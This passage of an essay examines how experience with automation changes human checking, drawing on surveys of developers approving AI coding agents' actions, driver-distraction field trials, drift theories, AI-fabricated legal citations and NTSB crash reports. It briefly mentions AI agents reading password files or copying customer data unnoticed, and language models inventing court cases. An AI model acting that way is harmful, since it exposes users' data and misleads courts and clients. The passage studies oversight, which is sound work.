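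Surveys can also show whether people who check agents less in one way check them more in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who had used agents for a median of twelve months. About half carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

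Reviewing an agent's code can't replace reviewing its actions, because an agent that reads a file of passwords while repairing a test may leave no trace of this in the repaired code. About a fifth of developers often approved access to sensitive files without close review, and 36 per cent often approved access to the internet and other connected services in the same way.

Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Wu and colleagues tested for this link in 77 combinations of development activity and action type and found it significant in 48. They found no link between autonomy and the use of safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can access. This is evidence, though not decisive, that people who let agents do more don't compensate with other protections. The analysis didn't test whether these developers interrupted their agents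 more, and 57 per cent of all respondents said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed.

Developers intervene mainly to keep the agent on task. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Monitoring may therefore be better at stopping a wrong approach, which takes minutes to develop, than a deletion, which takes a second.

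Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved more without close review, for six of the seven types of action. The survey didn't establish why, and because its respondents volunteered and described their own habits, the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

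### Knowing the task and knowing the tool

Someone who has used an agent for 750 sessions knows the agent well but may know little about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) looked at knowledge of the task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task from novice to expert. An accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce counts as an expert. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

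Experts let the agent do more between instructions. Each of their prompts led to about twelve actions, compared with five for a novice. Much of the gap reflects different kinds of work. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and other factors, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9 per cent more actions, which amounts to about 41 per cent more for an expert than for a novice.

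Experts also got better results. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4 per cent for novices and 15 per cent for experts. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of these troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

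These results suggest that users who understand the work can give an agent more freedom and still get good outcomes. They don't show that experts are better at checking the agent's work, because users were rated as experts partly based on what they asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it. Users may also look more knowledgeable when a session goes smoothly.

Understanding how the tool works may be less useful. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants to write a job application letter with one. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The assistant offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five.

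People who had seen the explanation understood the assistant better, but their final letters contained more errors. On average, 22.6 per cent of the suggestions they accepted contained a planted mistake, compared with 14.6 per cent in the other group. Accepting suggestions at random would have given about 40 per cent, so both groups used some judgement.

The difference between the groups is weak evidence. The difference in the share of faulty suggestions could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.084), though the groups differed more clearly in the number of faulty suggestions accepted per word of the letter (p = 0.015). Only 42 per cent of the group that saw the explanation were native English speakers, compared with 67 per cent of the other group. When Rismani and colleagues adjusted for native language, neither difference in faulty suggestions was statistically significant. An earlier pilot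 with eight people found a difference in the opposite direction.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made people trust the assistant too much, since they also found it easier to use. People may instead have paid more attention to the content of the suggestions than to their spelling. Either way, the experiment does not support the expectation that explaining how an AI system works will make people check it better. Knowing English grammar would have helped them, much as knowing accounting helps the accountant supervise a Python program.

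### Trust in chatbots over repeated use

Usage records from AI agents show what people do but not what they believe. Studies that repeatedly question chatbot users provide some evidence about belief, although the chatbots gave advice rather than running commands as agents do.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, another used one that had a summary of the person's answers to a questionnaire, and a third used one that started afresh each day. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness both rose by about 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point from the first day to the fifth. People also said they were more willing to take its advice. All three groups showed these increases, so the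 chatbot's memory can't explain them.

Participants' opinion of the chatbot improved over the week, even though they didn't find its responses any more appropriate by the end. This may be because nothing had gone wrong or because they had learned to ask better questions. The topic also changed from day to day, and some topics may have suited the chatbot better. Because relationship advice can't be checked against a set of correct answers, Akbulut and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra trust was deserved.

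*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) studied problem-solving by AI users over three rounds of questions. Their confidence in AI-assisted solutions to one complex problem rose from 63.6 to 93.8 per cent, but their ability to solve problems by themselves did not improve to match. AI tools may have improved between the rounds, which would justify some of that confidence. But people who can't solve a problem unaided are poorly placed to judge whether their confidence is justified.

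When Jones and colleagues told participants in their first experiment the right answers, participants' trust came to match the chatbot's accuracy more closely within four conversations. The share of disagreeing participants who were persuaded rose from 80 to 95 per cent for a chatbot that was always right, and fell from 56 to 35 per cent for one that was always wrong. A failing test gives a programmer the same kind of correction, but only for mistakes in the code. If an agent copies customer data to the wrong server while it works, every test may still pass.

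## From changed beliefs to rule-breaking use

A programmer who switches off an agent's permission prompts usually breaks no rule, because the maker offers the setting, but a driver who reads messages while a partially automated car steers breaks the maker's rules and often the law. Some of these drivers misunderstand what they must do while the car steers, while others understand but have decided, after months without trouble, that the rule is unnecessary.

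### Errors and violations

James Reason, a British psychologist, drew the standard distinction between errors and violations in *Human Error* (1990). People who make an error don't get the result they intended. They may carry out a sound plan wrongly, for example by pressing the wrong button (a slip) or forgetting a step (a lapse). Or they may correctly carry out a plan that is itself wrong (a mistake). A violation is a deliberate departure from practices that designers, managers or regulators consider necessary for safety. People who commit violations seldom mean to cause harm.

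Suppose four drivers look at their phones in the same kind of car.

| What the driver is thinking | Reason's category | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| "The car watches the road and will warn me" | Mistake | Explaining what the system needs from the driver |
| Nothing much; the phone lit up and the driver glanced at it | Slip | Silencing the phone |
| "I'm supposed to watch, but this car never gets it wrong" | Violation based on a false belief | Evidence of how often the car fails |
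| "This is risky, but the message is urgent" | Violation without a false belief | Enforcement, or a place to pull over |

A camera in the car would record the same behaviour in all four cases. Long experience is most likely to produce the third kind of driver, who once followed the rule but has since concluded that it isn't needed.

Reason and four colleagues tested the distinction between errors and violations by asking 520 drivers how often they did various things wrong. The answers fell into three clusters, which the researchers labelled violations, dangerous errors and fairly harmless lapses. Violations became less common with age but errors did not, which suggests that the two have different causes. In 2010 De Winter and Dodou combined many later studies that used the same questionnaire. Errors and violations were both only weakly correlated with self-reported crashes (about 0.10 and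 0.13), so neither score is much help in predicting who will crash.

It can be hard to tell which rule a user thinks is in force. Fortune (2025) contrasted Elon Musk's vision of Tesla owners typing at the wheel with the law in nearly every American state and with the Model Y manual, which prohibits using handheld devices with Autopilot on. An owner who heard only Musk might sincerely think the rule had changed.

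Other drivers know the rule and disagree with it. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, cite survey evidence that drivers do forbidden things more often, and for longer, when partial automation is on, and believe this is safer than doing them while driving by hand. Even if they are right, that doesn't justify doing these things, because the relevant comparison is with watching the road while the automation is on.

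### Volvo drivers over four weeks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have studied how these habits develop. They lent volunteers camera-equipped cars for four weeks. One car was a 2017 Volvo S90, whose partial automation, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

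IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month of using Volvo's Pilot Assist as they were at the start. Drivers counted as disengaged if they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. IIHS later found mistakes in how analysts had coded the Volvo videos and raised the figure to more than three times. The figure is based on ten drivers. IIHS excluded another ten, who had driven a Range Rover, because nobody had rechecked their data in the same way.

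The corrected paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), found no such rise with adaptive cruise control (ACC) alone. Drivers using ACC were about as engaged as when driving by hand, or more so. Automatic steering therefore seems to have caused the rise.

IIHS's correction also says that drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the beginning, but that figure probably compares driving with and without Pilot Assist. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a later report on the same ten people and 19 others, put the odds of hands-free driving in the second fortnight 17.4 times higher with Pilot Assist than without it, and 9.6 times higher than with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight. Hands-free driving still took up only 6.2 per cent of these drivers' time with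 the system.

The 29 drivers fell into three groups because Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the research. The first update kept the automatic steering on in more places, and the second made the reminder to hold the wheel more noticeable. Analysts recorded how much of their motorway driving time the drivers spent on distractions such as handling a phone, adjusting the controls, eating or grooming.

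| Group | Distracted in weeks 1–2: by hand / Pilot Assist (%) | Distracted in weeks 3–4: by hand / Pilot Assist (%) | Group's total hours with Pilot Assist: weeks 1–2 / 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 drivers, before both updates | 12.1 / 5.7 | 16.8 / 18.8 | 1.6 / 1.0 |
| B: 10 drivers, between the updates | 12.8 / 7.4 | 9.6 / 24.7 | 2.4 / 0.6 |
| C: 9 drivers, after both updates | 15.2 / 31.8 | 18.7 / 33.7 | 18.0 / 7.9 |

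Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they were more distracted with it. People who watch a new system closely until they trust it would show this pattern. But the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in total in the second fortnight, and were distracted for 24.7 per cent of that time, or roughly nine minutes. In group A, the original ten drivers, the rise in distraction could be due to chance.

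Only Group C's drivers were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time, and they were about as distracted in the first fortnight as in the second. They also drove far more on motorways, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups' training had emphasised its limits. Reagan and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these differences from those of the software updates. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues suggest that people who drive a lot on roads where the system works well may change their behaviour sooner. The Group C drivers' attention may also have slipped over the first few days, which fortnightly averages would hide.

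### What Tesla drivers learned from the reminders

Mueller and colleagues studied 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. If it sensed none for a while, it displayed a small icon and prompted the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the car added warning tones, and eventually slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

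Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 attention reminders. All but 72 ended at the silent first stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder (seconds) | 3.45 | 3.08 |
| Time taken to put a hand back on the wheel (seconds) | 2.77 | 2.81 |
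| Driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began (%) | 80 | 43 |

Escalated warnings fell by 64 per cent, but first-stage reminders rose by 26 per cent. In the moments around these reminders, drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time on other activities and 33 points more with both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder stopped. A manufacturer who counted only escalated warnings would wrongly conclude that drivers were paying more attention.

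The drivers had learned the safeguard's rule instead of its purpose, which was to keep them watching the road. The system could sense only whether they were turning the wheel. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, similarly says that people trained to treat a small movement of the wheel as paying attention will make that movement.

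These drivers had far more opportunity to learn about the reminders than about the danger. They received a reminder about every three miles, while American drivers overall have roughly one police-reported crash per half a million miles. At those rates, a driver would see more than 150,000 reminders for every crash. A driver who responds to each reminder and then goes back to a phone gets consistent evidence that this works.

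Some of the learning was probably harmless, or even good. In week 1, most reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor. A rough calculation from the table suggests that these reminders fell from about 213 per 1,000 miles in week 1 to 143 in week 4, while reminders to people with both hands off the wheel rose from about 53 to 190. The total number of reminders doesn't show either change. In Reason's terms, drivers seem to have made fewer errors about what the sensor needed and committed more violations of the hands-on rule.

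The evidence that drivers looked away from the road more is mixed. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time they spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by 9 percentage points, but the share spent looking at the car's central display fell by 8, so the share spent looking at the road seems to have changed little. Looking at the display may have been better than looking at a phone, since the display shows the speed and the state of the automation, though it also shows music and menus.

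Mueller and colleagues measured attention only during reminders and in the ten seconds before and after each one. If the cars averaged 60 miles an hour, those periods cover about an eighth of the driving with Autopilot on. They also had no comparison group of drivers who got no reminders. Such drivers might have looked away even more, so the study doesn't show that reminders make people less attentive.

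One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, which is another reason to be cautious about averages. In eight of the nine lockouts where analysts could see the driver's hands, the driver was touching the wheel when the first reminder appeared. Some of these drivers may simply have missed a silent icon. But Reagan and colleagues also cite interviews with Tesla owners, some of whom had deliberately interfered with the car's sensors to avoid reminders.

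### How driver monitoring has changed

The Volvos date from 2017 and the Teslas from 2020, and many newer cars use a camera to watch the driver's face. Tesla recalled about two million cars in 2023 to strengthen its checks on driver attention, and according to a manual quoted in Fortune, the cabin camera can detect a handheld device. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a Tesla system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but monitors whether their eyes are on the road and their hands are available.

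The European Union has required a distraction warning in every new car and van since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Service-Public's *New cars* (2026), a French government guide, explains that a camera checks the driver and the car sounds an alert after more than six seconds of inattention at speeds between 20 and 50 kilometres an hour. Alerts come sooner at higher speeds. Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on at the next start. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has also given driver monitoring more weight in its 2026 ratings.

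An eye-tracking camera measures something closer to attention than a steering-wheel sensor does, but drivers can still learn the rule it uses to judge whether they are attentive. After investigating two fatal crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that Ford's camera-based system did not deal effectively with repeated short distractions. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) calls for US performance requirements for driver monitoring, which do not yet exist.

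Most systems had weak safeguards when IIHS first rated them, with only one of 14 earning an acceptable rating, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) described an NBC News report that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos show that extreme cases still occur, but not how common they are or whether better monitoring has made them rarer.

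### Three accounts of drift

Drift is a gradual move away from the prescribed way of using a system, in steps that each seem harmless. Three researchers offered influential explanations of it between 1996 and 2000, all drawing on accidents in organisations.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured people at work as moving inside three boundaries. If they cross the first, the organisation loses too much money; if they cross the second, the work becomes unbearable; and if they cross the third, there is an accident. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both push the work towards the accident boundary.

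In Rasmussen's account, layers of protection hide that boundary. A driver who looks at a phone usually avoids a crash because the car brakes or another driver makes room. Each layer makes the others seem unnecessary, so people may let several lapse before anything goes wrong. Rasmussen recommended making the boundary visible and teaching people to cope near it, because he thought safety campaigns that only pushed people back from it would have to continue forever.

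The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals that hot gas was not supposed to damage. Engineers found damage from a flight in 1981, analysed it, decided that the seal still had a safety margin, and accepted the risk. They judged later damage partly against what they had already accepted. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

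Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting risk and didn't think they were doing anything wrong. In Reason's terms, this was a shared mistake, not a violation. People now often use Vaughan's phrase for workers who get used to breaking rules, which is almost the reverse of what she found.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, explained how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The written plan required fighters to check the area before other aircraft entered, but helicopter crews had got used to going in first. Each unit had adapted the rules to its own work, and this caused no trouble while the units worked separately. When they met, the fighter pilots relied on a rule that the helicopter crews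 no longer followed. Snook called this gradual departure of local practice from written procedure "practical drift".

The three accounts make different predictions.

| Account | Why practice moves | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | People save effort and money | More drift where a rule takes more effort to follow | Practice stays the same when effort and cost pressures change |
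| Vaughan | Groups judge new problems by those they have already accepted | Small steps, each with a justification the group believes | A large departure accepted at once, or members who knew they were breaking the rules |
| Snook | Separate groups adapt the rules to their own work | Accidents when groups suddenly depend on each other | Groups that have drifted apart cope as well as groups that haven't |

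The theories are harder to test than the table suggests. An investigator who begins with an accident can nearly always find earlier departures from procedure, but organisations that never had an accident may have departed from it just as often. Rasmussen's boundary is a particular problem because people often learn where it was only after crossing it. If an investigator uses the accident to locate the boundary, every accident confirms the theory. Researchers could avoid this by defining the boundary beforehand, for instance as a maximum time without looking at the road, and then varying how much effort it takes to follow the rule.

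The Volvo studies are a small test of the general idea of drift. The first two groups seem to have changed gradually, as one would expect from all three accounts. Drivers in the third group were heavily distracted from the first two weeks onward, so they either drifted within days or didn't drift at all. People can also start with a habit from another car or a belief from an advertisement.

Rasmussen's account best fits a person alone in a car, because it requires only that the person wants to save effort. Vaughan's requires a group that agrees on what is normal, which an online forum of car owners might provide. Snook's may apply to the driver and the car maker, since the maker designs the system assuming that the driver is watching the road, while the driver has come to assume that the system is monitoring it. These assumptions may cause no trouble for years, until the car encounters a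 situation it can't handle.

### Behavioural adaptation and risk homeostasis

Road safety researchers use a broader term, behavioural adaptation, for such changes. In 1990 an expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined it as behaviour that may follow a change to roads, vehicles or rules and that the people who made the change did not intend. Eating a sandwich while Pilot Assist steers is an example. The definition covers both safer and riskier behaviour. Because adaptation may or may not occur under this definition, no single result could show the definition to be false. Researchers can test only more specific claims, such as that drivers given automatic steering will use their phones more within a month.

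In 1982 Gerald Wilde, a psychologist in Canada, proposed a much bolder theory, called risk homeostasis. In this theory, each person has a target level of risk that they accept in return for the benefits of an activity. They compare it with the risk they perceive and adjust their behaviour until the two match, as a thermostat adjusts the heating to reach a set temperature. A safer car would therefore lead people to drive faster or pay less attention, and in the long run the accident rate per person would return to where it was. The rate would fall permanently only if people's target level of risk fell, for example because they were rewarded for driving without accidents.

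A study of taxis in Munich in the 1980s seemed to support Wilde. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, apparently because their drivers offset the benefit of better brakes by taking more risks. Observers who didn't know which taxis had the brakes rated the driving in the ones that did as riskier in several respects.

Other safety features have reduced harm, which would not have happened if drivers had fully compensated by taking more risks. Reagan and colleagues cite repeated findings that cars with crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, have fewer of the crashes those features are meant to prevent. Seat belts and electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, have also saved many lives. Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher at General Motors, compared Wilde's theory with accident data in 1986 and rejected it.

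Wilde's defenders can reply that people's target level of risk must have changed too, or that people used their safer cars to travel more. Unless someone measures the target independently, that reply could explain any result, so the theory stops making predictions. Wilde's original theory can be tested, though, and the evidence is mostly against it. Partial compensation remains plausible and seems to depend on the safety feature.

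In a 2000 review, James Hedlund argued that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, when it affects them, when they have a reason to change their behaviour and when they are free to do so. Drivers rarely notice stability control, but they constantly notice automatic steering, which relieves them of a tedious task, and a phone gives them something else to do. IIHS reported in 2020 that neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown a safety benefit from adding automatic steering to cruise control.

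Whether partial automation makes drivers safer overall depends on how much they compensate. Suppose that distraction triples the risk of a crash, with or without automation. Group C was distracted for 15.2 per cent of its time when driving by hand in the first fortnight, and for 31.8 per cent with Pilot Assist. Relative to a driver who is never distracted, the risk is then:

- driving by hand: 0.848 + (0.152 × 3) = 1.30
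- with Pilot Assist, before counting any benefit from the automation: 0.682 + (0.318 × 3) = 1.64

Pilot Assist would have to reduce the risk by about 20 per cent to make up for the extra distraction. If it reduced the risk by 30 per cent, drivers would be safer with it than without it, but the distraction would cancel part of the benefit. The threefold risk is an assumption. Automation might make a distraction less dangerous, because the car keeps its lane, or more dangerous, because drivers take longer to recover control. Reagan and colleagues say it is still unclear whether drivers are safer using partial automation.

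Compensation needn't involve a false belief. A driver may know exactly how much risk the system removes and choose to give up part of that safety gain to eat while driving. Others on the road might object to that choice, but it rests on a mistake only if the system removes less risk than the driver thinks. To find out whether drivers are mistaken, researchers would have to ask them what risk they expect as well as record what they do. The IIHS and MIT reports don't relate such beliefs to the behaviour recorded on video.

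### Lawyers who file unchecked citations

Lawyers who use AI face a similar choice about whether to check. Language models sometimes invent court cases or misdescribe real ones, and lawyers have a professional duty to make sure the cases they cite exist. But reading a case takes time, and an invented citation looks much like a real one.

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712 at the end of 2025. Many of the filers were representing themselves. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* lists 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026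 up to October. The monthly rate of these decisions was therefore more than twice as high in 2026 as in 2025.

More lawyers now use AI, and opponents and judges have learned to look for invented cases, so these figures don't show that lawyers have become more careless. Charlotin warns that the database covers only some of the fake citations and AI use in court filings. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many of those a lawyer checked, so the share with fake citations could be falling while the number of recorded cases rises.

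Some lawyers have misunderstood the tool. In the first well-known American case, in 2023, a New York lawyer told the court that he hadn't realised ChatGPT could invent cases. That explanation has become less believable. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. A lawyer who knows that these tools can invent citations but files without checking has broken a rule knowingly, whether because of a deadline or because the tool seemed reliable. Lawyers' own accounts are weak evidence of what they knew, since someone facing punishment has a reason to plead ignorance. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in the other side's legal fees and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

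The case counts don't record these lawyers' earlier experience, so they can't show whether the lawyers had stopped checking after a run of good results. With some tools, a long run of correct answers would have been unlikely. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research tools gave false or misleading answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. At 17 per cent, only about one user in six would get ten good answers in a row, and at 33 per cent about one in 50. A lawyer who trusted such a tool after frequent use was more likely to have missed its errors than to have received none. Newer tools may be much more accurate, which would make good experience a more plausible reason for not checking.

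One American state now requires court filings to include a statement verifying that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The rule makes lawyers' duty clear, but a lawyer could learn to add the statement without reading the cases, much as the Tesla drivers learned to answer the reminder. Software could check more directly whether a case exists, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider how courts might automate this. A lawyer who relied on that check alone could still cite a real case that doesn't support the argument.

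To test whether good experience with AI leads lawyers to stop checking its work, researchers could ask lawyers who got into trouble over an AI-assisted document how many they had filed before it, and how thoroughly they had checked those. If ignorance is the main cause, most of the trouble should come in a lawyer's first few AI-assisted filings. If good experience is the cause, it should come later, after the checks have become less thorough. Researchers would also have to question lawyers with similar experience who were never caught, because they may have stopped checking too.

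## What accident investigations found about operators' beliefs

Accident investigators start with the harm and work back to what the operator was thinking. To show that a false belief contributed, they need evidence that the operator held it and would have acted differently without it. Aircraft, cars and phones record much of what people did, but evidence of what they believed usually has to come from interviews, and some operators are dead or facing prosecution.

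### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slow and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died. The three pilots in the cockpit each told investigators shortly afterwards that they had expected the autothrottle, which controls engine power, to maintain the approach speed they had selected. Cox, the NTSB investigator who studied how the crew flew, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the autothrottle worked as Boeing designed it to.

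The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* reports that the aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he hoped would bring it down faster. The aircraft began to climb instead, because it was below the altitude selected in the autopilot. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which engine power stays wherever the pilot has left the levers. HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot, but nobody noticed it. The levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the speed fell from 169 knots to 109, well below the 137 the crew had selected.

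This was mode confusion, but the crew also misunderstood when the autothrottle would add power. If a 777 gets too slow with its autothrottle disconnected, the autothrottle normally activates and adds power, but not in HOLD mode. A pilot who saw the green HOLD indication but didn't know about this exception might still have expected the autothrottle to add power.

Informa Markets reports that the pilot flying had been impressed when an instructor demonstrated the wake-up feature in a simulator. The demonstration and the training slides left out the exception, and Boeing's manual was unclear about it. However, Cox found that one instructor, who had run into the exception several times himself, taught it to his students, including this pilot. So the pilot had heard about the exception but had only ever seen the feature work. The drivers in Beggiato and colleagues' road study similarly tended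 to forget limits they had read about but never encountered.

Asiana's policy probably strengthened the belief. The airline told pilots to use as much automation as possible, and expected them to switch on the autopilot and autothrottle soon after take-off and leave them on until the flight was nearly over.

The NTSB concluded that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, failed to monitor their speed and waited too long to abandon the landing. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the automation, its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, fatigue, and poor supervision by the instructor on board.

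There is strong evidence that the crew held the false belief. Many of the other Boeing 777 pilots whom investigators spoke to also didn't know that the autothrottle could go dormant, and they weren't trying to excuse a crash. But those pilots had been landing safely, so the belief alone doesn't explain the crash. Cox finds it hard to understand why nobody acted sooner. The day was clear, the runway was in full view, and lights beside it showed that the aircraft was too low. Nobody added power until 28 seconds after the speed fell below 137 knots. The false belief helps explain why the pilots weren't watching their speed, but it is a weaker explanation for why, after noticing the problem at about 200 feet, they didn't try to climb away until they were below 100.

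Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that they had reasonably believed the autothrottle would protect the speed in HOLD, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. KQED reports that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

### The Mountain View crash

The Tesla driver who died in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 knew that Autopilot made mistakes at the place where he crashed. He was a 38-year-old software engineer on his usual route to work. A motorway exit split off to the left of his lane, and a paved triangle between the exit and his lane led to the end of a concrete barrier. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes how Autopilot steered the car into the triangle, where some of the lane markings had faded, and sped up from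 about 63 to 71 miles an hour. The collision warning and automatic brakes, which Tesla had designed to recognise vehicles, did not respond.

Four days before the crash, the driver texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning." The car's records show that it steered left at what appears to be the same place that day and once in February. Both times the driver had his hands on the wheel and corrected it within two seconds. His family and a friend described many such incidents. Investigators examined only 15 days of records from his morning drives, so they may have missed others.

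His phone had recorded a strategy game running every morning that week while he was on his way to work with Autopilot on, including the morning of the text. In the eleven and a half minutes before the crash, the phone's data use was consistent with online play. The records couldn't show whether he was holding the phone, and his wife said he never played while driving.

The driver's beliefs are hard to reconstruct. He knew he was supposed to keep his hands on the wheel, since his wife remembered someone telling him so, and he watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time. He also had little reason to think the swerving had been fixed, because the car swerved again a week after it received new software on 12 March.

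The driver may have come to believe that he could always correct the swerve. Two successful corrections would support that belief, although he was holding the wheel both times. Or he may have understood the danger but lost track of where he was while playing. Only the first explanation requires a false belief, and that belief is about himself rather than the car.

The driver had little reason to keep hold of the wheel. At his speed, and with another vehicle ahead, Autopilot displayed a warning only after three minutes without detecting his hands. On the final trip, it detected no force on the wheel for about a third of the time it was on. During its last stretch of use, almost 19 minutes, it gave two visual warnings, one of which escalated to a sound.

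The NTSB concluded that the crash happened because Autopilot's limitations led it to steer into the triangle and the driver didn't respond. It attributed his lack of response to distraction, probably by the game, and to overreliance on Autopilot. It added that the car's ineffective monitoring had "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness." Dekker's charge of circularity applies less here than to many accident reports, because the phone and the steering wheel provided evidence of inattention that didn't depend on the crash, although that evidence couldn't show why he was inattentive.

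The road was also dangerous for people steering by hand. Vehicles had hit the cushion at the end of that barrier at least five times in three years. A Toyota had crushed it eleven days before the Tesla crash, and nobody had replaced it, which made the Tesla driver's injuries worse.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

Five days before the Mountain View crash, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. Uber was developing the system and paid an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that the operator had been operating the car for about 19 minutes that evening.

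The car's sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. Uber hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television programme, looked up about a second before the car hit the woman.

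The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Managers could review video of the operators but rarely did.

The operator's beliefs are much less clear. She had driven the same route many times and could have come to believe, after many uneventful laps, that looking away was harmless. She could equally have known it was risky and looked away out of boredom. She told investigators that she had been watching the system's display and hadn't used her phone until after the crash. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, so her account is poor evidence of what she thought. The case shows a failure of supervision more clearly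 than a mistaken belief.

Uber's mistake may be the better documented one. The company relied on a single operator as the last safeguard and seldom checked whether that person was watching. Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why that job is hard to do well.

### Kyle Shanahan's crash

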